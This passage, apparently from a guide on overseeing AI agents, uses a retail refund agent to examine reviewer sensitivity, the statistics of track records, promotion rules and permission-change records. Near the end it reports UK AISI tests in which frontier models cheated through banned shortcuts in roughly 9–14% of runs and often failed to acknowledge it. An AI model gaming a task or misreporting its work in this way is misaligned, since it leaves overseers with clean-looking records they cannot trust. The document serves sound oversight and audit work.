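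Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats the officers would find. They still consider the scores useful for comparing officers, because officers who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. A retailer that plants absurdly large refunds would have the same problem, and its clerk might learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

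Seeding also changes the behavior it measures. People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, and airports project threats partly to make them less rare. If seeding makes the refund clerk more alert, the measurement will overstate the clerk's sensitivity in months when the retailer isn't seeding.

*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows how a testing program can deteriorate. It reviewed testing by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. The TSA uses the results to maintain its image library. It may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and it re-examines those that officers often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. But nearly 14% of airports reported no results at all in fiscal year 2013. The TSA blamed older X-ray machines that couldn't upload results automatically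 and new ones whose software was incompatible with the projection system, which was therefore off for long periods. GAO has since marked its recommendation to collect complete results as implemented.

The TSA also tests officers by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local staff had been running these tests, and in 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Officers did worse on the contractor's tests. Early findings suggested that the local tests had not been kept secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding people whom the officers wouldn't recognize. The retailer therefore has good reason to keep the clerk's own team out of the seeding.

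### Is the reviewer tired, or used to the prompts?

If the clerk misses most seeded errors, one possible explanation is decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears people down and leads them to make easy choices.

The most famous evidence that reviewers check less as they tire comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. They proposed that tired judges fell back on the default of refusing. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2, which fits the idea that refusing was easier.

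Critics proposed other causes. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argued in 2011 that prisoners seen soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the effect. If judges try to keep sessions to a certain length, they may take a break instead of starting a case that looks long. Since favorable rulings take longer, the last cases before a break would then mostly be refusals, even if the judges weren't tired. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* dismisses the finding, arguing that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect.

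Danziger and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that judges didn't know the details of upcoming cases when they chose to take a break. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analyzed new data from the same parole system. They found a similar but weaker pattern, which remained when they accounted for lawyers, and little sign that it arose mainly because judges aimed for a certain session length. Two of the four worked on the original study, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The order of cases may well matter in these hearings, but the drop from 65% to nearly zero is a poor guide to how much a tired reviewer's decisions will change.

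The Swedish study is a stronger test of fatigue itself. Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They compared nurses who took calls during the same afternoon hours but had been at work for either about 6.5 hours or about 35 minutes. They also compared calls just before and just after a break. They predicted that tired nurses would rely more on their usual rating for each type of call and give higher ratings overall. The nurses did neither to any meaningful extent, and in all four main tests the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

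This doesn't rule out fatigue among reviewers of AI agents. The study measured changes in nurses' ratings but didn't check whether they were right, and the nurses had software to guide them. Other researchers do report effects. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate on days when they issued many. But Andersson and colleagues point out that most research looks for patterns in existing records without deciding on the analysis in advance, which makes it easy to find an effect that isn't there.

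*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) warns that writers on AI in law use the doubtful story of the hungry judges to argue for automated decision aids. A manager could likewise argue that clerks get tired and agents don't, but that argument would need evidence about the retailer's own clerks.

Habituation to repeated prompts is a better-supported explanation for careless approvals, and it can occur without fatigue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes some of the evidence. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. In a large 2013 field study, Akhawe and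 Felt showed that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends heavily on their design.

These studies are closer to the clerk's situation than the research on judges and nurses, because they concern prompts that people can dismiss with a click. The Swedish nurses handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, each from a different patient with a problem to assess. The clerk sees 200 refund proposals a day, nearly all alike and probably nearly all correct. But people installing an app or browsing the web aren't paid to check, so a conscientious clerk may do better.

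Fatigue and habituation call for different remedies. A tired clerk should recover after a break, but a habituated clerk will be just as inattentive the next morning and may need fewer or more varied prompts. Spreading the seeded errors across the day and over several months could show which is happening, but 20 errors would be far too few, since that would leave only ten for the morning and ten for the afternoon.

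### What the reviewer can see

A clerk may also miss an error because the screen doesn't show it. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file. The request looked harmless, but the agent had earlier copied the raw invoice data into that file.

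The researchers compared four approval screens, with 20 people using each. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, but put the likely consequence of approval in one statement and linked it to the supporting events.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
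| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people with the consequence view approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30. The consequence view also relies on software to trace where data came from, and in a separate test that software detected 89.2% of violations. When the software misses a violation, a reviewer might trust the summary and approve the request.

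The volunteers were unpaid, and they saw far more unsafe requests than most reviewers would. A clerk who rarely sees an error might do worse with any of these screens. Still, the results affect how an auditor should read review times and seeded checks. Review times could fall after a redesign because the new screen is easier to use. A seeded check measures the clerk and the screen together. If the screen shows only a customer's name and an amount, even an attentive clerk will approve a duplicate refund, so someone should confirm beforehand that each planted error is visible.

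### Is this surveillance?

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several of these measures but acknowledge that they amount to workplace surveillance. An employer could collect the data to protect oversight and later use it to rate employees. Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score. A clerk judged on review time can leave each proposal open for 30 seconds, and one judged on opening the details can open them without reading them.

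One reply is to limit what the employer does with the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. This limit is hard to maintain. At airports, for example, officers with low scores can lose the right to screen bags until they pass a test. High stakes may also distort the results. After officers complained that anxiety was hurting their performance on annual certification tests, the TSA added practice runs and spread the tests over the year. Its officials credited these changes with raising pass rates.

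Another reply is that reviewers may benefit from the feedback. Airport officers almost never see a real bomb, so without projected threats they would have little way of knowing whether they could spot one. A clerk who hasn't seen a wrong refund in months is in a similar position. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that such feedback can improve officers' motivation, especially if they find the images realistic.

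Seeded checks are also less intrusive than logging every click, because the retailer needs to record only how the clerk handled the planted proposals and how many correct ones the clerk rejected. They are harder to game too, provided the planted errors look real, because the clerk has to find them to score well. The retailer can tell staff that it plants errors without saying when, and if there is a team, it can report results for the whole group. A single clerk's score can't be anonymous, so the retailer should at least record the workload next to it. If sensitivity falls after the queue triples, the retailer should first question the manager who let the queue grow.

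## How much track record justifies removing a human approval?

Three hundred approvals without a correction are good evidence that the refund agent is wrong less than about 1% of the time, if the clerk would have noticed every error. If the clerk notices only 30% of errors, the agent's error rate could be above 3% with the same record. Whether either rate is low enough depends on the cost of a wrong refund and of the clerk's time. Both rates are also based on past refunds by the current agent, and future refunds or a changed agent may have a different error rate.

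### What to count

An organization should decide what to count before it looks at the results, and count it separately for each action class.

| Measure | At the retailer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Proposals the clerk approves, with or without changes, as a share of all proposals | It can be 100% even if the clerk has to fix every amount |
| Unmodified approval rate | Proposals the clerk approves without changes, as a share of all proposals | It rises when the clerk stops reading |
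| Correction rate | Proposals the clerk changes or rejects, as a share of those reviewed | It falls when the clerk stops reading |
| Rollback rate | Refunds that staff later reverse, as a share of refunds paid | It looks low until complaints and audits come in |
| Incident severity | Money lost on each wrong refund | An average can hide one very large loss |
| Consistency | Share of cases the agent gets right on every one of several tries | The log can't show it, because each refund happens once |

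Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns about organizations leaving proposals out of the denominator when they calculate approval rates. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 proposals. The clerk approves 900 unchanged, approves 40 after changing the amount, rejects 40 and lets 20 expire. The unmodified approval rate is 90%. It rises to 91.8% if the retailer leaves out the expired proposals, and to 95.7% if it also leaves out the rejected ones by counting only refunds that went out. The last figure would pass a 95% threshold that Jarmak found in a practitioner's article, which gave no measurements to support it.

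Combining action classes causes a similar problem, because the combined rate can hold steady while the agent gets better at $15 refunds and worse at $150 ones. A refund paid yesterday may still draw a complaint, so the retailer should calculate its rollback rate only on refunds old enough for complaints to have arrived.

Another common measure is the human intervention rate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, counts manual approvals as interventions, along with rollbacks and other corrections. By that definition, removing an approval step automatically lowers the rate, even if the agent is getting worse, so a drop after the change isn't evidence that the agent has improved.

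Consistency matters because two agents with the same average success rate can need different supervision. One agent might always fail on the same tenth of cases, while another fails unpredictably on a tenth of its attempts at any case. If the retailer ran every case five times, the first agent would get 90% of cases right all five times, and the second only about 59%. The retailer could learn which cases the first agent gets wrong and send them to a clerk, but it couldn't do that with the second.

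*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran this kind of test on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Consistency was modest throughout, and overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One of the two sets of tasks simulated a customer service desk, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. These results give the retailer a reason to replay its own past cases several times each, but the set had only 26 tasks, so they don't forecast what the retailer will find.

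### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the agent gets each refund wrong with probability *e*, and errors are independent of each other. The chance of *n* correct refunds in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *e* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent has handled *n* refunds without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 correct refunds, the limit is 0.99%, or about two wrong refunds a day at 200 a day. An agent with a higher error rate would produce 300 correct refunds in a row less than one time in 20. The limit isn't an estimate of the error rate, which may be zero.

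Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this formula to criticize the rule of thumb that ten clean approvals are enough, because ten clean cases can't rule out an error rate as high as 25.9%. They propose that an organization choose the error rate it can tolerate for each class of action and calculate the required number of clean cases from that. A tolerance of 5% requires 59 clean cases, and a tolerance of 0.5% requires 598. Taneja and Weber's company sells software that applies such rules, but the formula is standard.

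They say they know of no way to tell from the approval record alone how the agent would do without its reviewer. A seeded check provides some of that information.

### Allowing for errors the clerk missed

The 0.99% limit from the 300 clean approvals covers only errors that the clerk would catch. To get a limit on the agent's total error rate, the retailer has to divide 0.99% by the share of errors the clerk catches.

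In the seeded check, the clerk caught 6 of 20 errors, or 30%, with a confidence interval from about 12% to 54%:

| Clerk's sensitivity | Upper limit on the agent's error rate | Wrong refunds a day, at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 54% | 1.8% | 4 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 6 to 7 |
| 12% | 8.3% | 17 |

A cautious auditor would use the figure in the bottom row, because the seeded check can't rule it out. That figure combines two limits, either of which could be wrong, so the retailer can be at least 92.5% confident in it instead of 95%. The retailer also has to assume that the clerk was as attentive to the 300 real proposals as during the seeded check, and that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones.

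If the retailer removed the clerk, all six or seven of these wrong refunds could go out each day. At 30% sensitivity, the clerk would catch about two of them and miss the rest, so removing the clerk would add at most about two wrong refunds a day. That limit is the same whatever the clerk's sensitivity, because the 300 clean approvals are direct evidence of how rarely the clerk catches anything.

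The manager's record is therefore better evidence that this clerk's approvals do little than that the agent is reliable. The record could justify removing the approval step, but the retailer should also consider fixing that step. If a better screen helped the clerk catch 80% of wrong refunds, that might be as many as five a day.

### How low is low enough?

The retailer can work out a tolerable error rate from its costs. At a minute each, 200 approvals a day take the clerk three hours and 20 minutes, which costs $80 at $24 an hour. If the average wrong refund costs $60, removing the clerk breaks even when 1.33 more wrong refunds go through each day, or 0.67% of refunds. The 300 clean approvals don't rule out two more a day, which would cost $120. About 450 would be enough to rule out a rate above 0.67%, and the clerk would get through the other 150 in less than a day.

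For small refunds, it can take little evidence to justify removing a poor approval step. But the calculation leaves out the value of repairing the step, and it assumes that the refunds will stay the same without a clerk, when fraudsters may notice that nobody is checking.

Using the average loss to decide whether to remove an approval works for refunds under $200 because the ceiling limits each loss. An agent that can delete a database may do no harm for a year and then cost more than it has saved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calculates risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. It leaves this risk out of its overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe.

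For harms like that, an organization might want an error rate below 1 in 10,000. The number of clean cases it would need is usually out of reach:

| Highest tolerable error rate | Clean cases, if the reviewer catches every error | Clean cases, if the reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99,857 |

At 200 cases a day, reviewing 29,956 cases would take 150 working days with a perfect reviewer, and reviewing 99,857 would take about two years with one who catches 30% of errors. Even then, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about five errors a year at this volume. Jarmak concludes that some actions can't earn more autonomy from an organization's own record, however clean, because the organization will never see enough of them. Taneja and Weber also conclude that a clean record isn't enough for some actions, arguing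 that it doesn't make them any easier to undo. Their software sorts actions into 33 classes, and 13 of those, including deployments and changes to access rights, never become eligible to run unattended.

Insisting on a clean record also turns away good agents. Suppose the retailer would accept an error rate of 0.5% but not 1.5%. If it requires 199 clean cases in a row, an agent at 1.5% passes 5% of the time, but an agent at 0.5% passes only 37% of the time. A better test would check 880 refunds carefully and allow up to seven errors. The worse agent would still pass about 5% of the time, and the better one about 92%. Jarmak recommends doing this kind of calculation, known as a power analysis, before anyone looks at the record, which requires the organization to say how large a difference would change its decision.

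### Errors that share a cause

The formula treats each refund as a separate test, but refunds resemble each other. At 200 a day, the retailer's 300 proposals cover only a day and a half, so they may all come from one week's promotion and include none of the unusual returns that follow a holiday. If the agent misreads the return policy for one brand of shoes, it will get every refund for those shoes wrong. In the extreme case, all refunds for the same product are right or wrong together. If the 300 refunds covered only 20 products, they would then amount to 20 tests, and the limit would be 13.9% instead of 1%. The right limit is probably between the two, so the retailer should spread its sample over products, weeks and kinds of complaint.

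A shared cause can also make two safeguards fail at once. Suppose the agent and the payment system's own check each miss 1% of duplicate refunds. If their failures are independent, one duplicate in 10,000 gets past both. If both rely on the same faulty order record, one in 100 could. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why average success rates are not enough to limit the risk of a sequence of events.

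They mainly study what a record of only failed attempts implies about someone who can keep trying. They analyze tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, but the same reasoning could apply to a fraudster at the refund desk. Suppose a fraud takes four steps, and the retailer has tested each step ten times without fooling the agent. If every failure sends the fraudster back to the beginning, this record is enough to put an upper bound of 1% on the chance of a successful fraud over 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as an attempt. If the fraudster keeps their progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. A refund agent that remembers a half-verified claim when the customer returns is therefore harder to certify than one that starts over.

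Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, points out that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right would complete 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, if errors are independent. Alenezi considers this an upper limit because errors can cascade, but the true figure could be higher if errors cluster in a few difficult tasks and leave more of the others error-free. Agents may also notice and repair their own mistakes. The retailer can avoid the issue by counting finished refunds instead of the steps within them.

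### Promotion rules

Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* gives the most explicit published rule. An agent first only observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then proposes actions for a person to approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. A person must authorize each move to the next stage. Moves after the first also require a correction rate that is both low and falling, and a pass from any validated automatic scorer. To check whether the rate is falling, the organization divides the agent's work on one skill into windows of *N* outputs and compares the latest window with the one three windows earlier.

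The required fall is meant to show that the agent has learned something, which makes sense for an apprentice. A reviewer who is losing interest can produce the same fall, as with this agent, which is wrong 10% of the time throughout:

| Window | Agent's error rate | Reviewer's sensitivity | Recorded correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
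| 4 | 10% | 30% | 3% |

If the limit is 4%, this agent meets both numerical conditions in the fourth window. Dividing each correction rate by the sensitivity in that window would show that nothing had improved, but the organization could do this only if it ran a seeded check in every window. An automatic scorer might also catch the problem, provided it doesn't learn from the same reviewer. One of the scorers that Weber and Taneja suggest compares new outputs with approved examples, which could include errors the reviewer missed.

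The rule also fails at the other extreme. The refund agent has had no corrections, so its rate can't fall, and it could never be promoted unless someone corrected it first. An agent with a steady, accurately measured error rate of 1% would show a fall from one window of 100 to the next only about 35% of the time, purely by chance. An organization could fix this by dropping the required fall and using the upper limit on the error rate, adjusted for sensitivity.

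Taneja and Weber's later rule, which requires an unbroken run of clean approvals, avoids this problem with an agent that starts well. But the count resets to zero after every rejection, which they acknowledge adds a lot of reviewing. An agent with an error rate of exactly 5% would need 392 reviews on average to get 59 approvals in a row.

The resets also weaken the guarantee, because the 95% confidence applies to one set of 59 cases, and an agent that can keep trying will eventually get 59 in a row. Even with a reviewer who caught every error, an agent that was wrong 10% of the time would do so after about 5,000 proposals on average, or 25 working days at the refund desk. The retailer should limit the number of tries or count all the cases since the last change to the agent. A longer record with a few errors can be stronger evidence than a short clean one. Two errors in 1,000 carefully checked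 refunds give an upper limit of about 0.63% on the error rate, compared with 1% for none in 300.

Jarmak declines to give a universal threshold. In Jarmak's approach, an organization defines one action class and what counts as a correct outcome, records every proposal, estimates the uncertainty, and widens the agent's authority by one step if the evidence supports it. Jarmak also compares measures with one another. If unmodified approvals and rollbacks are both rising, for example, the reviewer may be letting more errors through, which argues against widening the agent's authority. Before the agent gets more authority, reviewers should be able to predict what an action will affect and explain how to undo it. This approach is less vulnerable to reviewer fatigue than a correction rate alone, but nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions. Jarmak acknowledges that it rests on one practitioner's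 account and one controlled study.

*Soei* relies less on the reviewer because it looks for independent checks of the agent's work, such as a test run after the last edit. Before an agent can hand back code without approval of each step, its claims of completion must all be verified or clearly flagged, its unverified work must stay below a target, and it must leak no credentials. Before it can run several sessions that build on each other, its claim precision must reach 95%, meaning that a check followed the last edit for at least 95% of the tasks it marked as complete.

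Current practice falls far short of that. In 45 real coding sessions, *Soei* found such a check for only 42.2% of completed tasks. About 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without one. All the sessions came from one developer using one product. The prototype can't tell whether a check passed, so it counts a failed test as verification. Even so, the approach would suit the refund desk, where a script could confirm that each order exists, that the return is within the deadline, and that the customer hasn't already been refunded.

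*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) addresses reviewer fatigue more directly. It proposes classifying an agent by how people actually supervise it. If the settings require approval but the logs show people approving everything by reflex, the institution must treat the agent as having the next higher level of autonomy. The retailer's agent would therefore already count as more autonomous than its settings suggest, and the retailer would have to justify that autonomy before granting the manager's request for more.

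### When the agent or the work changes

A track record applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and work that produced it. Jarmak gives the example that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that the same agent can safely replace credentials. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists changes that ordinarily invalidate earlier evidence, including a new kind of use, an action with greater consequences, and a change of model or surrounding software that could alter behavior.

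The list also includes removing a critical control. If the clerk's approval is one, the change the manager wants would invalidate the record that supports it. This makes some sense, because the agent has only recommended refunds so far. With auto-approve on, it would move money, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* puts in a separate and much riskier action class. The 300 proposals are still useful evidence about the agent's judgment, but they don't show what happens when a payment fails halfway and the agent tries again.

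It is tempting to assume that a newer model will be at least as reliable as the old one. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are a reason to check. They looked for cheating, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut to the goal through actions that the rules ban or that fall outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model:

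| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

The differences between the three GPT models are small enough to be chance, so they aren't good evidence that a newer version cheats less. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that researchers attribute this tendency to how developers train their models. The rates could be much lower at a refund desk than in hacking exercises. But cheating is a particular problem for track records, because a log that records only whether the agent reached its goal will count a successful cheat as a clean case. The agent's own account may not reveal the cheating either, since the models often failed to acknowledge it.

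However, starting again after every change would be too strict. If the retailer needed 150 working days of evidence, the vendor might well replace the model before the retailer had collected it all. Some changes also matter less than others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, most models still performed well when the researchers renamed data fields, changed formats or made tools fail. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning affected some models much more. The tests covered only a few of the changes an agent might encounter, but the results suggest that a retailer should be at least as careful about editing the agent's instructions as about updating a tool.

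As a practical compromise, the retailer can keep a few hundred past cases with carefully checked answers and run each new version on them. Comparing the old and new versions case by case can reveal differences that don't show up in their averages. If the results match, the retailer has some reason to rely on the old version's record, though the stored cases won't include kinds of fraud that appeared later.

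### Cheaper ways to gather evidence

A clerk's routine approvals are a slow way to learn about an agent, especially if the clerk misses most errors. Three hundred refunds checked by someone who catches every error provide as much evidence as about 1,000 approved by this clerk. The retailer could pick the 300 at random from refunds it has already paid, so no customer would have to wait.

Shadow running avoids the clerk's tendency to agree with the agent. The agent records what it would do but takes no action, and the clerk handles the same case without seeing the agent's answer. A supervisor then reviews the cases where they disagree. Because the clerk has to handle each case in full instead of approving a proposal, it makes sense to use shadow running on a sample. At ten cases a day, the retailer would have 300 after six weeks, covering more products and situations than a day and a half of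 approvals. The agent could also work through a year of old refunds much faster, at little cost beyond computing.

Shadow running won't reveal a mistake that the clerk and the agent both make. Old decisions used for comparison may also have been wrong. And the retailer won't learn whether customers would change their stories to get a refund, because customers can't react to an agent that takes no action.

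To find that out, the retailer has to let the agent act, but it can limit the losses from errors. It might start by allowing up to 100 refunds a day, each under $20. At an error rate of 8.3%, the most pessimistic figure above, about eight refunds a day would be wrong, and the retailer would lose at most about $166 a day. After a week, it would have 500 unattended refunds to check, and it could raise the ceiling to $50 if the results met a standard it had set beforehand. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes limits on the size and speed of transactions among the controls that an institution should record and test.

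Such limits should change with the evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks and IT systems, observes that failures mostly waste time at low levels of autonomy but can mean unsafe changes and late rollbacks at high levels. It therefore specifies the tools, evidence, approvals and budgets for each level. This is a design rule, not a measured result, but it addresses a weakness of relying on a track record alone, which can't easily prove that a very large loss is rare. A retailer can prevent such a loss by capping the day's total.

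The evidence from each stage still applies mainly to the kind of case handled at that stage. Refunds under $20 probably attract little organized fraud, so a month of them without problems is weak evidence about how the agent would handle refunds of $200. The retailer can allow for this by having a person continue to decide a random tenth of cases at each new level, without seeing the agent's answer. This takes about a tenth of the labor of deciding every case and continues to provide evidence after the approval step is removed.

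## What should be written down when a permission changes?

Suppose the retailer gathers better evidence and switches on auto-approve. A year later, an auditor can see in the payment system that refunds under $200 go out without a clerk's approval, but not why the retailer allowed this. To find out, the auditor needs a permission-change record, an entry made at the time of the decision that states what the organization granted, who granted it, on what evidence and for what reason.

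### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

Even an organization that doesn't care why permissions were granted needs to record who granted them, as well as what each agent may do now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export. The agent got its authority from a managing agent, which got its own from the organization. If the organization then revokes the managing agent's grant, every grant that depended on it lapses, and the system should block the export unless the organization had also authorized the exporting agent directly. A list of current permissions made before the revocation would have been the same with or without that direct authorization.

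Choi and colleagues prove that with ten agents and a single permission, at least 2^45 (about 35 trillion) different sets of grants can produce the same picture of who has access through whom. For any two of these sets, some series of later changes would require different decisions. Storing the grants themselves is enough to tell the sets apart, and takes little space.

A short summary of the event history is not enough. Choi and colleagues gave four language models brief extracts from the history and asked them to decide pairs of cases that looked alike but had opposite correct answers. The models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they got both right in 15 or 16 pairs.

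The same reasoning applies to evidence, though Choi and colleagues don't extend it to that. Two retailers might have identical settings for different reasons. One switched on auto-approve after carefully checking 1,000 refunds, and the other relied on 300 approvals by its clerk. If both then learned that their clerks had stopped reading what they approved, only the second would have lost the basis for its decision. A complete history of grants wouldn't show which retailer was affected, because it wouldn't include the evidence.

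### The fields of the record

| Field | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Action class | Whether the evidence concerns the same actions that the agent may now take |
| Old and new permission | How much changed, and whether the live settings match the decision |
| Requester | Who wanted the change, and how often that person asks for more |
| Approver | Whether someone other than the requester decided, and had the authority to |
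| Who benefits | Whether the approver also stood to gain, for example by meeting a target for labor costs |
| Evidence and its date | Whether the evidence existed before the decision, and whether someone else gets the same result from it |
| Alternatives considered | Whether there was a safer way to save the same labor |
| Stated reason, including labor saved | Whether anyone compared the hours saved with the cost of errors, and whether the saving materialized |
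| Confidence | Whether the approver knew about the gaps in the evidence |
| Reversal condition | What finding would have led to a different decision, and whether it has since turned up |
| Expiry date | Whether the grant is still valid or has continued only because nobody ended it |
| Model and tool versions | Whether the evidence comes from the agent that is running now |

The evidence field should point to the test results, because an auditor can't recheck a summary such as "tested successfully". The test date matters because people can run a test after the decision to defend it.

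The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that organizations should clearly record such delegations. The limit on authority alone would not have prevented the outage at Amazon Web Services, because the agent had no more access than the engineer it worked for. But a record of the old and new permissions might have prompted someone to ask whether the agent needed all that access.

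Expiry dates are easy to overlook when software grants the permission. IMDA describes the default settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. The user can therefore create a standing permission with one click, and may not think of it as a decision.

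A detailed record of a permission change can still leave out the reason for it. In *Provable Compliance*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a product from their company, ChainIT, that keeps a permanent record of each grant to an agent. The record includes the grantor, the permitted purpose, the spending limits, the period and the conditions for revocation. An auditor could use it to establish whether a payment was authorized. But the listed fields don't include the evidence for the grant or the reason somebody wanted it, so the auditor couldn't tell from them whether the agent had earned the permission or somebody had granted it for convenience.

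### The condition that would have changed the decision

The reversal condition is the field most relevant to the auditor's question. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice in a delegation should be recorded with the condition that would have changed it, in a form a third party can test. He defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning the approver would have said yes whatever the request contained. If a record has no reversal condition and a reader can't infer one from the reasons given, the reader can't tell from the record whether the approval was a rubber stamp.

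Lumbroso's format for recording a decision has five parts:

- **Options:** the alternatives that were really available.
- **Recommendation:** the chosen option, and who recommended it.
- **Rationale:** why that option is better than the others.
- **Confidence:** how sure the recommender is, and why.
- **Falsifier:** the evidence or change of circumstances that would lead to a revision.

The format comes from architecture decision records, which Michael Nygard described in 2011. In these short documents, software developers explain a design choice to whoever maintains the system later. Lumbroso's version requires the writer to state the alternatives, their confidence in the decision, and what would show it was wrong. The permission-change record needs more fields, such as who benefits and when the grant expires, because it also has to help an auditor examine the people involved.

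Falsifiers are hard to write well. One of Lumbroso's examples is the choice of how a mobile app keeps its users logged in. A useful falsifier is that the choice would change if a security review required the app to cut off access at the user's next request. A useless one is that a mistake would take a week of work to undo, because that describes the effort of changing course rather than a reason to do it. All ten falsifiers that Lumbroso audited from his own projects had this fault. If people who work with the format every day make this mistake, a busy refunds manager probably will too. "We can always bring the clerk back" is the same mistake, because it describes how easily the retailer could reverse the grant.

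Lumbroso proposes a test of whether a record is informative. The tester shows only the record to a reader who took no part in the decision, then changes one fact about the situation and asks the reader whether the decision would still stand. If an AI model made the original choice, the tester then gives the same version of the model the original task twice, once unchanged and once with the new fact, without showing it the record. The tester compares the model's choices with the reader's prediction. A mismatch is worth investigating because the record may omit the real reason for the decision, but the model may also just be inconsistent.

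Nobody can rerun the refunds manager in this way, so only the reader's part of the test can be used for human decisions. That part shows whether the record is specific enough to support a prediction, but not whether the reasons in it are the real ones.

The evidence for Lumbroso's proposal is thin. He reports on three of his own projects, in which he delegated work to AI models and kept track of their reasons, and he presents them as illustrations, not controlled evidence. He accepts that someone with his experience might have done as well without the format, and he hasn't yet run the two-part test, even on his own example. The case for reversal conditions therefore rests mainly on logic, not on his results.

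Requiring reasons only for exceptions to a policy can leave important decisions unexplained. In Virginia, judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies saw a checked box if a risk score recommended an alternative to prison. The state required written reasons for sentences outside the guideline range, but it had widened the range to include the recommended alternatives, so judges didn't have to explain why they followed or ignored a recommendation. Lumbroso cites a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study can't show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap. But the state had no record of the reasons for any one of these sentences. A retailer that requires reasons only for exceptions could also end up with no record of why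 it made a decision if it widens its policy to cover that decision.

### A weak record and a strong one

Here is a weak record for the refund agent:

> We turned on auto-approve for small refunds. The agent has performed well, with 300 approvals and no issues, and manual review is slowing the team down. We can switch it back if there are problems. The refunds manager approved the change.

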